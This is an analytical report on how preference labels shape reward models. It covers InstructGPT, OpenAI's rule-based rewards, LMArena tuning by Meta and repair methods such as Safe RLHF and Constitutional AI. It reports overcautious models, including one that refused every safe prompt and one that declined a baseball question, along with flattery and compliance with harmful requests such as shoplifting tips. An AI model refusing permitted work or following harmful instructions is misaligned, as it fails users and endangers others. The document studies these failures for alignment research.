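Three years earlier, OpenAI had knowingly trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, under one set of priorities and tested it under another. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how about 40 contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers. The contractors' instructions put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when they labeled training data, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first when they judged the finished models, "since this is what we really care about".

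The second set of instructions only partly reversed the first. Evaluators could still prefer the more helpful answer if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not in a high-stakes area such as medical advice or loan applications. For borderline cases, the instructions suggested that evaluators ask which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant.

The mismatch had a practical reason. Putting harmlessness first in training would have meant teaching the model to refuse some requests. Ouyang and colleagues thought different applications would need different limits, and they worried that a model trained to refuse might also turn down innocuous requests, a problem Bai and colleagues reported a month later.

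InstructGPT did well despite the change in priorities. Evaluators preferred the largest version's answers to those of GPT-3, the model it started from, 85% of the time. On tasks where the answer should use only the text supplied, InstructGPT models made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. At least one kind of truthfulness evidently improved even though the labels put helpfulness first.

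When the prompt asked for respectful language, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that request the advantage disappeared, and when the prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that their models' greatest limitation may be that they usually follow instructions even when doing so could cause real harm. InstructGPT did this when it gave tips for stealing from a grocery store, in a response that Bai and colleagues printed.

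The training priorities probably contributed, but a model that follows instructions better will also follow harmful instructions better. To separate the two effects, OpenAI would have needed an otherwise identical model whose training labels put harmlessness first.

The 85% win rate is also inconclusive, because the priorities conflicted on few prompts. Both sets of instructions would usually favour the same answer to an ordinary request for a story or a list of ideas. Labellers marked about 7% of the reward model's training prompts as containing sensitive content. In the evaluation, problems such as harmful advice were too rare to show significant differences between models.

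The same paper reports a smaller failure, which came from an instruction that OpenAI did want labellers to follow. It told them to reward epistemic humility, meaning a willingness to admit uncertainty. When someone asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that labellers tended to reward any hedged answer and that the reward model learned to do the same. A humble answer to a hard question also hedges, so the two can be told apart only on easy questions such as this one.

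### Unclear and outdated safety labels

By 2024 OpenAI was training its models to refuse harmful requests and wanted to control how they refused. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) propose scoring answers against written rules, partly because they had trouble with human labels.

Some of the problems came from instructions that were not specific enough. In one experiment, annotators ranked answers to people who had mentioned self-harm, and some favoured answers that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which people in other countries could not have used. The choice seemed sensible to the annotators, but OpenAI wanted answers that would suit users anywhere. Mu and colleagues note that correcting this kind of problem often requires new labels.

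#### A model that refused everything

A more serious failure happened with annotators who knew the policy well and had labelled similar prompts for months. They collected four answers to each prompt and scored them from 1 to 7. They were instructed to collect diverse answers, but not told how many of the safe prompts should include an unnecessary refusal as a bad example. Only a third of the safe prompts included one, so refusals in the safety data served as good examples three times as often as bad ones.

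The first model that OpenAI trained with these safety labels refused every safe prompt in the test set. It also got a perfect safety score, so a team that tested only for unsafe answers would have missed the problem. The safety labels made up 1% of the reward model's data, and the rest concerned helpfulness. But the helpfulness data contained no requests for unsafe content, so little other data influenced how the reward model scored answers to prompts that sounded sensitive. When such prompts were safe, it scored unnecessary refusals almost as highly as helpful answers.

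This could happen even if every annotator labeled correctly. As in Bai and colleagues' red-teaming data, the labels lacked the comparisons that would have taught the reward model when refusing is wrong. Mu and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing one of the weaker answers to each safe prompt with a refusal from a list of about 50. The model trained on the changed data no longer refused everything.

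The repair was incomplete. In a human evaluation, the second model still refused about 15% of safe prompts, compared with about 2% for a model trained only on helpfulness data. The second model apologised and declined when someone asked for the perfect strategy for stealing a base in baseball.

#### When the policy changes

Labels can also become wrong when the policy behind them changes. Mu and colleagues trained a model on safety labels they describe as outdated and tested it against their current policy. For requests the model should refuse outright, the policy called for only a brief apology and a statement that it can't help, without judging the user. None of the model's answers to these requests met this standard, while 93.8% of answers from a model trained on current labels did.

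The standard is specific to OpenAI's policy in that paper, and the explained refusals Anthropic wanted from its assistant would also have failed it. A developer who reuses another company's refusal labels also adopts that company's idea of a good refusal, even if both agree on which requests to refuse.

The model trained on the old labels scored 0.0%, and so did a model trained only on helpfulness data. Training on the old labels had not taught the new style, but this score does not show that it made the model less safe. The two sets of safety data may also have differed in ways besides the policy, and each model used its own set for both fine-tuning and the reward.

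Keeping labels current takes continual work. Mu and colleagues describe weekly audits of annotators' choices, followed by new instructions and sometimes by discarding data or collecting it again. A fault may not appear until a full training run has finished, as happened with the model that refused everything. Their paper promotes an alternative to human labels, so they have some reason to emphasise the effort, but these steps would be hard to avoid in any project whose policy keeps changing.

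### Tuning to LMArena votes

A high rank on LMArena brings attention, so developers have a reason to optimize for its visitors' votes. Meta's entry in April 2025 showed how much a model's rank could depend on which version the developer submitted.

In its launch announcement for the Llama 4 models, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Meta said that Llama 4 Maverick performed well for its cost and that an "experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on LMArena. That version ranked second. Meta released a different Maverick model to the public, which ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

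Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that users noticed the substitution because the released model lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style they had seen on the site. LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's contests, in which the model's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and updated its policies.

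Style explains some of the high rank but probably not all of it. LMArena can adjust for features such as length and formatting, and with that adjustment the experimental model fell only from second to fifth. The fall to 32nd also exaggerates the difference in quality, because the scores of neighbouring models are often very close. Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, attributed the uneven quality people saw to implementations that still needed adjustment, and denied that Meta had trained on test sets. Faulty implementations could have made the released model worse, but they would not explain why Meta built a separate version for chat.

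It is also unclear what data Meta used. "Human preference" could refer to LMArena votes, labels from Meta's own annotators, or both. The case is good evidence that Meta promoted Llama 4 with a score from a model customised to please people, but much weaker evidence that Meta trained that model on LMArena votes.

#### The dispute over private testing

Three weeks after Llama 4 launched, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tested 27 private variants on LMArena before the release. A developer could test many variants and publish only the best-scoring one. The paper discloses that several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on LMArena. The site's operators also have an interest in defending the rankings.

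Choosing the best of many scores can help a developer in two ways. The first is luck, since the highest of 27 scores will tend to be too high even if all the variants are equally good. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model and got scores of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. They also ran a simulation, but their paper reports conflicting gains, about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another.

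The operators, now called Arena, replied that the two copies' margins of error overlapped and that the simulation's results depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much variants differ. Arena estimates that luck adds about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and that the gain disappears as new votes come in. Arena has the better argument on this point, since new votes do correct a lucky score.

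Fresh votes do not remove the second advantage, which is finding a variant that voters really do prefer. Singh and colleagues tested two versions of a larger model that had both done well on Cohere's internal measures. The versions scored 1059 and 1097, with nine other models between them, although even here the margins of error overlap slightly. Arena argues that any sizeable gain must come from substantial improvements to the model, and that helping developers find their best model is good. This is right if "best" means the model that visitors to the site prefer. For a developer who wants accurate or safe answers, whether the gain is an improvement depends on how well the votes measure those qualities, and the audit of LMArena's labels gives reason to doubt that they measure safety well.

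#### Training on LMArena data

Singh and colleagues also tested how much a developer could gain by training on LMArena data. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model three times, changing only the share of LMArena data in the training mixture. They then used GPT-4o to compare each version's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from LMArena.

| Share of LMArena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
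|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate on ArenaHard more than doubled while knowledge did not improve, which Singh and colleagues take as a sign of overfitting to the site. Arena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed test judged by a model, so the result does not directly measure human votes. Singh and colleagues point out that ArenaHard results correlate very closely with LMArena's rankings, but a correlation across existing models may not hold for one trained on similar prompts.

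The experiment is also limited as evidence about preference labels because it used supervised fine-tuning and did not train a reward model on votes. The gain may come largely from practice on the kinds of prompts that visitors write. Those prompts are repetitive, and 7.3% of those Cohere received in December 2024 reappeared word for word in January. The small, uneven change in MMLU is not good evidence of harm. The result shows that data from the site helps a model on a test built from the site, but this improvement need not extend to other subjects.

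In response to the criticism, Arena said it would state explicitly that any developer may test several variants before release. If a developer had tested more than ten at once, Arena would mark the new model's score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes arrived. These rules should reduce the role of luck, but developers can still build models to suit voters' tastes.

### What case reports can establish

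The GPT-4o update shows that feedback can pull a widely used product away from its developer's aims, even at a company with expert testers and several layers of evaluation. The reported cases, including this one, cannot show how often this happens. Most of them involve OpenAI, which may only mean that OpenAI published more about its mistakes. Problems are also reported only if somebody notices them. Flattery and emoji are easy to see, but a model that became slightly more confident about wrong dates might never attract attention.

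The cause of a failure is harder to establish than the failure itself. Mu and colleagues came closest to showing a cause when they added the missing refusals and retrained the model, after which the extreme behaviour disappeared. The equivalent test for GPT-4o would be to retrain the April update without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal and measure how much flattery remained.

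## Tests of repairs

Some repairs keep every old label and change only how training uses the labels, while others keep little more than the prompts. Keeping more of the dataset saves money, but the reward then depends more on what the original annotators were asked to judge.

### Separate labels and a limit on harm

The least wasteful repair is to keep judgments of helpfulness and safety separate. Meta trained a reward model for each in Llama 2, then combined their scores with a hand-written rule. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) instead adjusts the balance between the two objectives during training. Its crowdworkers ranked the same pairs of answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and marked each answer safe or unsafe after checking it against 14 kinds of harm.

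The helpfulness labels train an ordinary reward model, R. The harmlessness labels train a cost model, C, which gives more harmful answers higher scores. If a is the more harmful answer of a pair and b the less harmful one,

loss = −log σ(C(a) − C(b)) − log σ(s_a · C(a)) − log σ(s_b · C(b)),

where s is +1 for an answer marked unsafe and −1 for one marked safe. The safety marks supply the natural zero that pairwise labels lack, because the last two terms push unsafe answers above zero and safe ones below it. Only then does it make sense to put a limit on the cost:

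maximise the average of R(x, y), subject to (average of C(x, y)) + d ≤ 0.

The developer chooses d, and a larger d demands safer answers. Dai and colleagues solve the problem with a Lagrangian, which turns the limit into a price λ:

minimise over the policy, and maximise over λ ≥ 0: −(average R) + λ · (average C + d).

The penalty on harm increases because λ rises while the average cost exceeds the limit. Once the average cost is below the limit, λ falls and helpfulness gets more weight in training again.

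Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers to the test prompts harmful before training and 2.45% after three rounds. Human evaluators also found the final model considerably more helpful. Separating the questions can't explain all of the improvement, because each round also added new labels and the later rounds added prompts from successful attacks on the model.

Dai and colleagues had crowdworkers give a single overall preference on the first round's answers. Agreement between workers was 61.65%, compared with 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for harmlessness when workers judged the two qualities separately. A policy trained on the single preference became more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than with Safe RLHF.

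They also tried subtracting the cost from the reward with seven fixed weights on the cost, ranging from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights sacrificed one objective for the other, and even the moderate ones did worse than a weight adjusted during training, according to GPT-4. This is a little surprising, because in theory a well-chosen fixed weight should lead to much the same optimum. Adjusting the weight may help because it removes the need to find the right one in advance, or because it changes how the policy reaches the optimum.

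The main weakness is that the limit applies to an average. Suppose 95% of answers have a cost of −2 and 5% have a cost of +10. The average is −1.4, which satisfies the limit for d = 1, although one answer in twenty is seriously harmful. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that the method does not formally guarantee that the finished model meets even the average limit. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists several successors, including HC-RLHF, which adds a high-confidence guarantee, and RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs. Any such guarantee still concerns the cost model's scores, and the cost models in Safe RLHF ranked only 74–76% of held-out pairs correctly.

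Old datasets rarely contain everything this method needs. HH-RLHF has one question per pair and no safety marks, so a developer can train on its two parts separately but would have to pay for the marks that set the zero point. Helpfulness scores can't replace them. *BeaverTails* (2023), which introduced this style of annotation, found no significant correlation between the helpfulness reward and the safety mark.

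### Several scores with learned weights

Two scores may be too few for a dataset such as UltraFeedback, which rates four aspects of each answer. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) introduced ArmoRM, a reward model that keeps such ratings apart until the last step. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes software for analysing reward models, gives a plain account of its structure. ArmoRM gives each response 19 scores, and a small gating network reads the prompt and produces 19 weights that sum to one. Leaving out a correction for bias, the reward is

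r(x, y) = g₁(x) · r₁(x, y) + … + g₁₉(x) · r₁₉(x, y).

A question about medicine could then put most of the weight on correctness, and a request for a limerick could put it elsewhere.

The weights come from a gating network, which developers train on ordinary chosen and rejected pairs, about a million of them in ArmoRM's case. If those pairs mix answers to several labelling questions, the weights will too, and the original problem returns. The gating network also takes only the prompt as input, so a request for shoplifting tips framed as part of a novel could get the weights that suit fiction.

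Detailed ratings are also scarce. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) averaged the scores of a weak multi-attribute model with those of a better, separately trained Bradley–Terry model. When they used the averages to pick the best of many responses, the picks were worse than those made with the Bradley–Terry model alone.

Their July 2025 paper trains both kinds of score on one shared network instead. Let f(x, y) be the network's internal representation of a response. A vector w turns it into a single preference score, and a matrix M turns it into attribute scores:

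loss = −log σ(w · [f(x, chosen) − f(x, rejected)]) + ‖M f(x′, y′) − ratings‖².

The preference pairs and the ratings need not cover the same responses, so a developer could combine a large old dataset of pairs with a small new set of ratings. With 40,000 pairs and the human ratings in HelpSteer2, joint training raised the RewardBench result for a 7-billion-parameter model's attribute scores from 66.0 to 79.9. The preference score also improved, rising from 64.2 to 71.0 for a 2-billion-parameter model, with the largest gain on safety.

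Zhang and colleagues prove that a high preference score implies a minimum average attribute score, assuming that preferences and ratings are positively correlated. This assumption is reasonable when both describe general quality, but much less safe for repurposed labels. For example, if the preference labels show which answer is more harmless and the ratings measure helpfulness, the correlation could be negative on hostile prompts, in which case the guarantee would not apply.

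### Giving the reward model the question

A reward model that takes the labelling question as input can learn both opposite labels on the grocery pair without contradiction, whereas distributional preference learning only detects that some context is missing.

Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, divide a reward model's error into two parts. Let Δ(c) be one response's true lead over another in context c, let Δ̂(c) be the model's estimate of that lead, and let ĉ be the context the model assumes. Then

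|Δ(c) − Δ̂(ĉ)| ≤ |Δ(c) − Δ̂(c)| + |Δ̂(c) − Δ̂(ĉ)|.

The first term on the right is the error the model would make even with the correct context, and the second is the error from assuming the wrong context. A developer who has the original labelling question can remove the second term by supplying it to the model. The first term depends on whether the model uses the context it is given.

Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write more than 20,000 examples in which changing the context, such as the criterion for judging, reverses which response is preferred. For example, a prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One criterion favors an essay on nutrition and history, and the other favors an essay on the pizza industry. Without special training, a 7-billion-parameter reward model picked the right response 86.7% of the time when given the criterion. Training on such reversals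 raised this to 98.5%.

A harder test is whether a model will follow a criterion that contradicts the labels it learned from. Pitis and colleagues took 1,000 votes from Chatbot Arena and told each model that they wanted bad examples, so poor responses should get higher ratings. A model that followed this instruction fully would reverse its usual choices. The last column of the table shows how often it would then agree with the votes.

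| Model | Agreement with votes, no criterion | Agreement when asked for bad examples | Agreement after a full reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraRM, 13B | 77.1% | 71.9% | 22.9% |
| Mistral reward model, 7B | 77.6% | 64.8% | 22.4% |
| The same Mistral model, trained on reversals | 77.2% | 51.8% | 22.8% |
| Llama 3 Instruct, 70B | 77.8% | 35.2% | 22.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 72.0% | 39.3% | 28.0% |

The instruction had little effect on UltraRM. Even the model trained on reversals got only about halfway, despite its near-perfect score on examples like the pizza one. Asking for bad answers is unusual, and a switch from "more helpful" to "more harmless" may be easier to follow. The models also date from 2024. Still, adding the labelling question to the input doesn't guarantee that the reward model will use it.

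Lost instructions are hard to reconstruct from the prompt and responses alone. When GPT-4 guessed a context for each Chatbot Arena pair, the model trained on reversals gained less than one point. Labelled examples helped more in a separate test, where GPT-4 inferred a labeller's profile from 32 of their choices. The inferred profile raised the same model's accuracy from 52.8% to 76.2%, and the true profile raised it to 80.3%. However, the labellers were simulated, and each followed one profile throughout, which a crowd of workers would not do.

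In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) train a reward model to apply any principle stated in words. Given a principle, a prompt and a list of responses, the model generates reasoning about them, then scores and ranks the responses. They trained it on 150 principles and tested it on 50 others. The model ordered 81.9% of pairs correctly, compared with 63–71% for three ordinary reward models. GPT-4.1, without this training, scored 82.5%.

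Applying an unfamiliar principle is an easier test than applying one that reverses the training labels. Typical principles in the collection favour an encouraging tone or a clear structure, and ordinary reward models would not have reached 71% if the principles often went against their usual preferences. The answer key may also inflate the method's score. Four language models produced the rankings by consensus, and Yu and colleagues kept only those that two human checkers accepted, which probably removed principles that people and models interpret differently.

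Better evidence comes from a benchmark with pairs of answers in which the wrong one is longer and better formatted. RewardAnything got 84.4% of these pairs right when told to put accuracy above style. An ordinary reward model from Skywork got 52.6%, and the model that RewardAnything was trained from got 74.4%. Most of the advantage over Skywork therefore existed before the special training, but the result suggests that a written principle can counteract the bias toward length and formatting that reward models often learn from preference labels.

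### New labels for old prompts

If the old labels answer the wrong question, the prompts may still be useful. Anthropic took this route in December 2022, eight months after it described HH-RLHF. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, reused about 42,000 red-teaming prompts written by people and had a model generate another 140,000. They kept the human labels for helpfulness and replaced those for harmlessness in two stages:

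1. A helpful model answered each hostile prompt, criticised its answer according to a written principle, and revised it. The researchers fine-tuned a new model on the revisions.
2. The new model wrote two answers to each prompt. Another model picked the better one under a principle drawn at random from a list of 16, for example one asking which response is less harmful.

The researchers then pooled these labels with the human ones and trained a single reward model, without separating the questions. But the revised answers usually engaged with the request and explained the objection, which gave the reward model examples of a kind of refusal that was scarce in the original red-teaming data. The resulting assistant was almost never evasive, and crowdworkers judged it less harmful than earlier models that were equally helpful.

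The comparison slightly favours the new method because evaluators were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, whereas the workers who labelled the older model's training data judged harm alone. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues say that asking only about harm probably produced a lot of data favouring evasive answers. The result is good evidence that the old labels did not suit the new target, but it doesn't show that a model labels better than people who answer the same question.

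A labelling model's labels also depend on how it interprets the question. The assistant became preachy when trained for too long on these labels, or told users who had sent hostile prompts that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help. Mu and colleagues object that a principle such as "choose the response that is less harmful" leaves the model to decide what harmful means.

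Their rule-based rewards leave it less to decide. They break OpenAI's policy into yes-or-no statements, for instance that a refusal contains a short apology or that it judges the user. A language model estimates the probability φ that each statement is true of a response, and the total reward is

r(x, y) = helpfulness reward + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_nφ_n.

The weights come from a quick fit to synthetic answers that the policy has already put in order. People labelled only 518 responses, which the researchers used to tune the grader's instructions. These are the results of the human evaluation:

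| Training data | Answers without unsafe content | Safe prompts not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Helpfulness labels and human safety labels | 100.0% | 84.7% |
| Helpfulness labels and rules | 97.3% | 97.0% |

Training with the rules instead of human labels lowered safety by almost three points but avoided most of the unnecessary refusals. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad the remaining unsafe answers are. Rules can also repair an existing reward model. When Mu and colleagues added them to one trained on outdated safety labels, the policy became safer and refused 10% fewer safe prompts.

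The method depends heavily on the grader. The largest grader judged 93.6% of the statements correctly and the smallest 43.8%, and models trained with smaller graders refused more safe prompts. The method also needs a policy precise enough to write as statements, which may be possible for refusals but is harder for good advice.

People can also relabel old prompts. In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) assembled 150,000 examples for a reward model called POLAR, mostly with prompts from HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback. They kept the two old responses to these prompts and added a third from a strong recent model such as GPT-4o or DeepSeek-R1. Company staff then ranked all three. The third response matters because both original answers are poor in much of HH-RLHF's harmless part, and relabelling can't improve them.

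POLAR also differs from an ordinary reward model in that it compares each response with a reference answer and is pre-trained, before seeing any human labels, to detect whether the same model wrote two texts. Dou and colleagues removed these features one at a time and used each 7-billion-parameter reward model to train the same policy, which averaged 56.5 on 20 benchmarks beforehand. A conventional reward model fitted to the new rankings raised that average to 59.7. Adding reference answers raised it to 60.8, and adding the pre-training raised it to 63.2. These two features therefore account for about half of the gain. No run used the original labels, so the results do not show how much of the other half came from relabelling.

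Relabeling also requires asking annotators about the new objective. The staff ranked responses by preference and by how well they followed instructions, an awkward standard when a prompt asks for help with a crime. The smaller POLAR model scored 74.2% on harmlessness comparisons, slightly below the 75.9% of a Skywork model that it beat on average.

### Deciding whether to reuse a dataset

A developer can find out with fairly little work whether any of these repairs is necessary. In an example with invented numbers, a team has inherited 100,000 pairs labelled for helpfulness and wants to reward answers that are helpful within its safety policy.

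The team first finds out how the labels were collected, including the exact wording of the instructions, who the labellers were, how they handled ties, and whether anyone later filtered or reversed the labels. Before looking at the labels, it writes a rule for marking prompts as contentious, such as any request that touches on crime, weapons or self-harm, including in fiction. If it chose these prompts after seeing where the labels disagreed, the contentious group would show high disagreement because of how it was chosen.

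One group of people answers the target question about 300 randomly drawn pairs, with the old labels hidden. A second group answers the original question about the same pairs. Their answers give a baseline for how much labels differ when the question stays the same.

| Prompts | Pairs | Old label matches target question | Old label matches repeat of original question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 240 | 207 (86%) | 206 (86%) |
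| Contentious | 60 | 27 (45%) | 46 (77%) |
| All | 300 | 234 (78%) | 252 (84%) |

The 95% margin of error for a proportion p from n pairs is roughly 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n). For the overall figure of 78%, this is 4.7 points, so the true rate is probably between 73% and 83%. Half of the 66 mismatches fall on a fifth of the prompts, so the earlier agreement formula, which assumes independent errors, would be misleading here.

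For the contentious prompts, the margin is 12.6 points, so the range is 32% to 58%. On these prompts, the old labels could be slightly useful, worthless or wrong more often than right. The drop from the baseline is clearer, at 32 points with a margin of about 17. Changing the question evidently changes many answers on contentious prompts and hardly any on ordinary ones.

To narrow the range, the team labels another 240 contentious pairs under the target question, and 99 match. In total, 126 of 300 now match, or 42%, with a range from 36% to 48%, so the old labels are wrong more often than right on these pairs. When the team recalculates the overall match rate, it must weight contentious prompts by their true share of 20%, which gives 0.8 × 86% + 0.2 × 42%, or about 77%.

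The team can keep the old labels on ordinary prompts, where switching to the new question causes no measurable loss. On contentious prompts, it should discard the old labels and pay for about 20,000 new ones. If it instead reversed the old labels, as Movva and colleagues did with some LMArena votes, they would match the target only 58% of the time.

Conditioning makes sense if the team also needs a measure of pure helpfulness, since the old labels still measure it reasonably well. The team would specify the objective in the reward model's input, or train a separate score for each objective, and then check on held-out contentious pairs that changing the objective changes the ranking. If agreement had been close to 50% on ordinary prompts as well, only the prompts and perhaps the responses would be worth keeping.

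A random sample of 300 pairs has about a 5% chance of missing a problem that affects 1% of the dataset. In this dataset 1% is 1,000 pairs, as many as Movva and colleagues flipped when they sharply changed a reward model's safety score. The team should also search for the conflicts it fears most and label some of those pairs separately. Labellers can also record whether the chosen response is acceptable by itself. If it often isn't, the team needs better responses before it pays for more labels.
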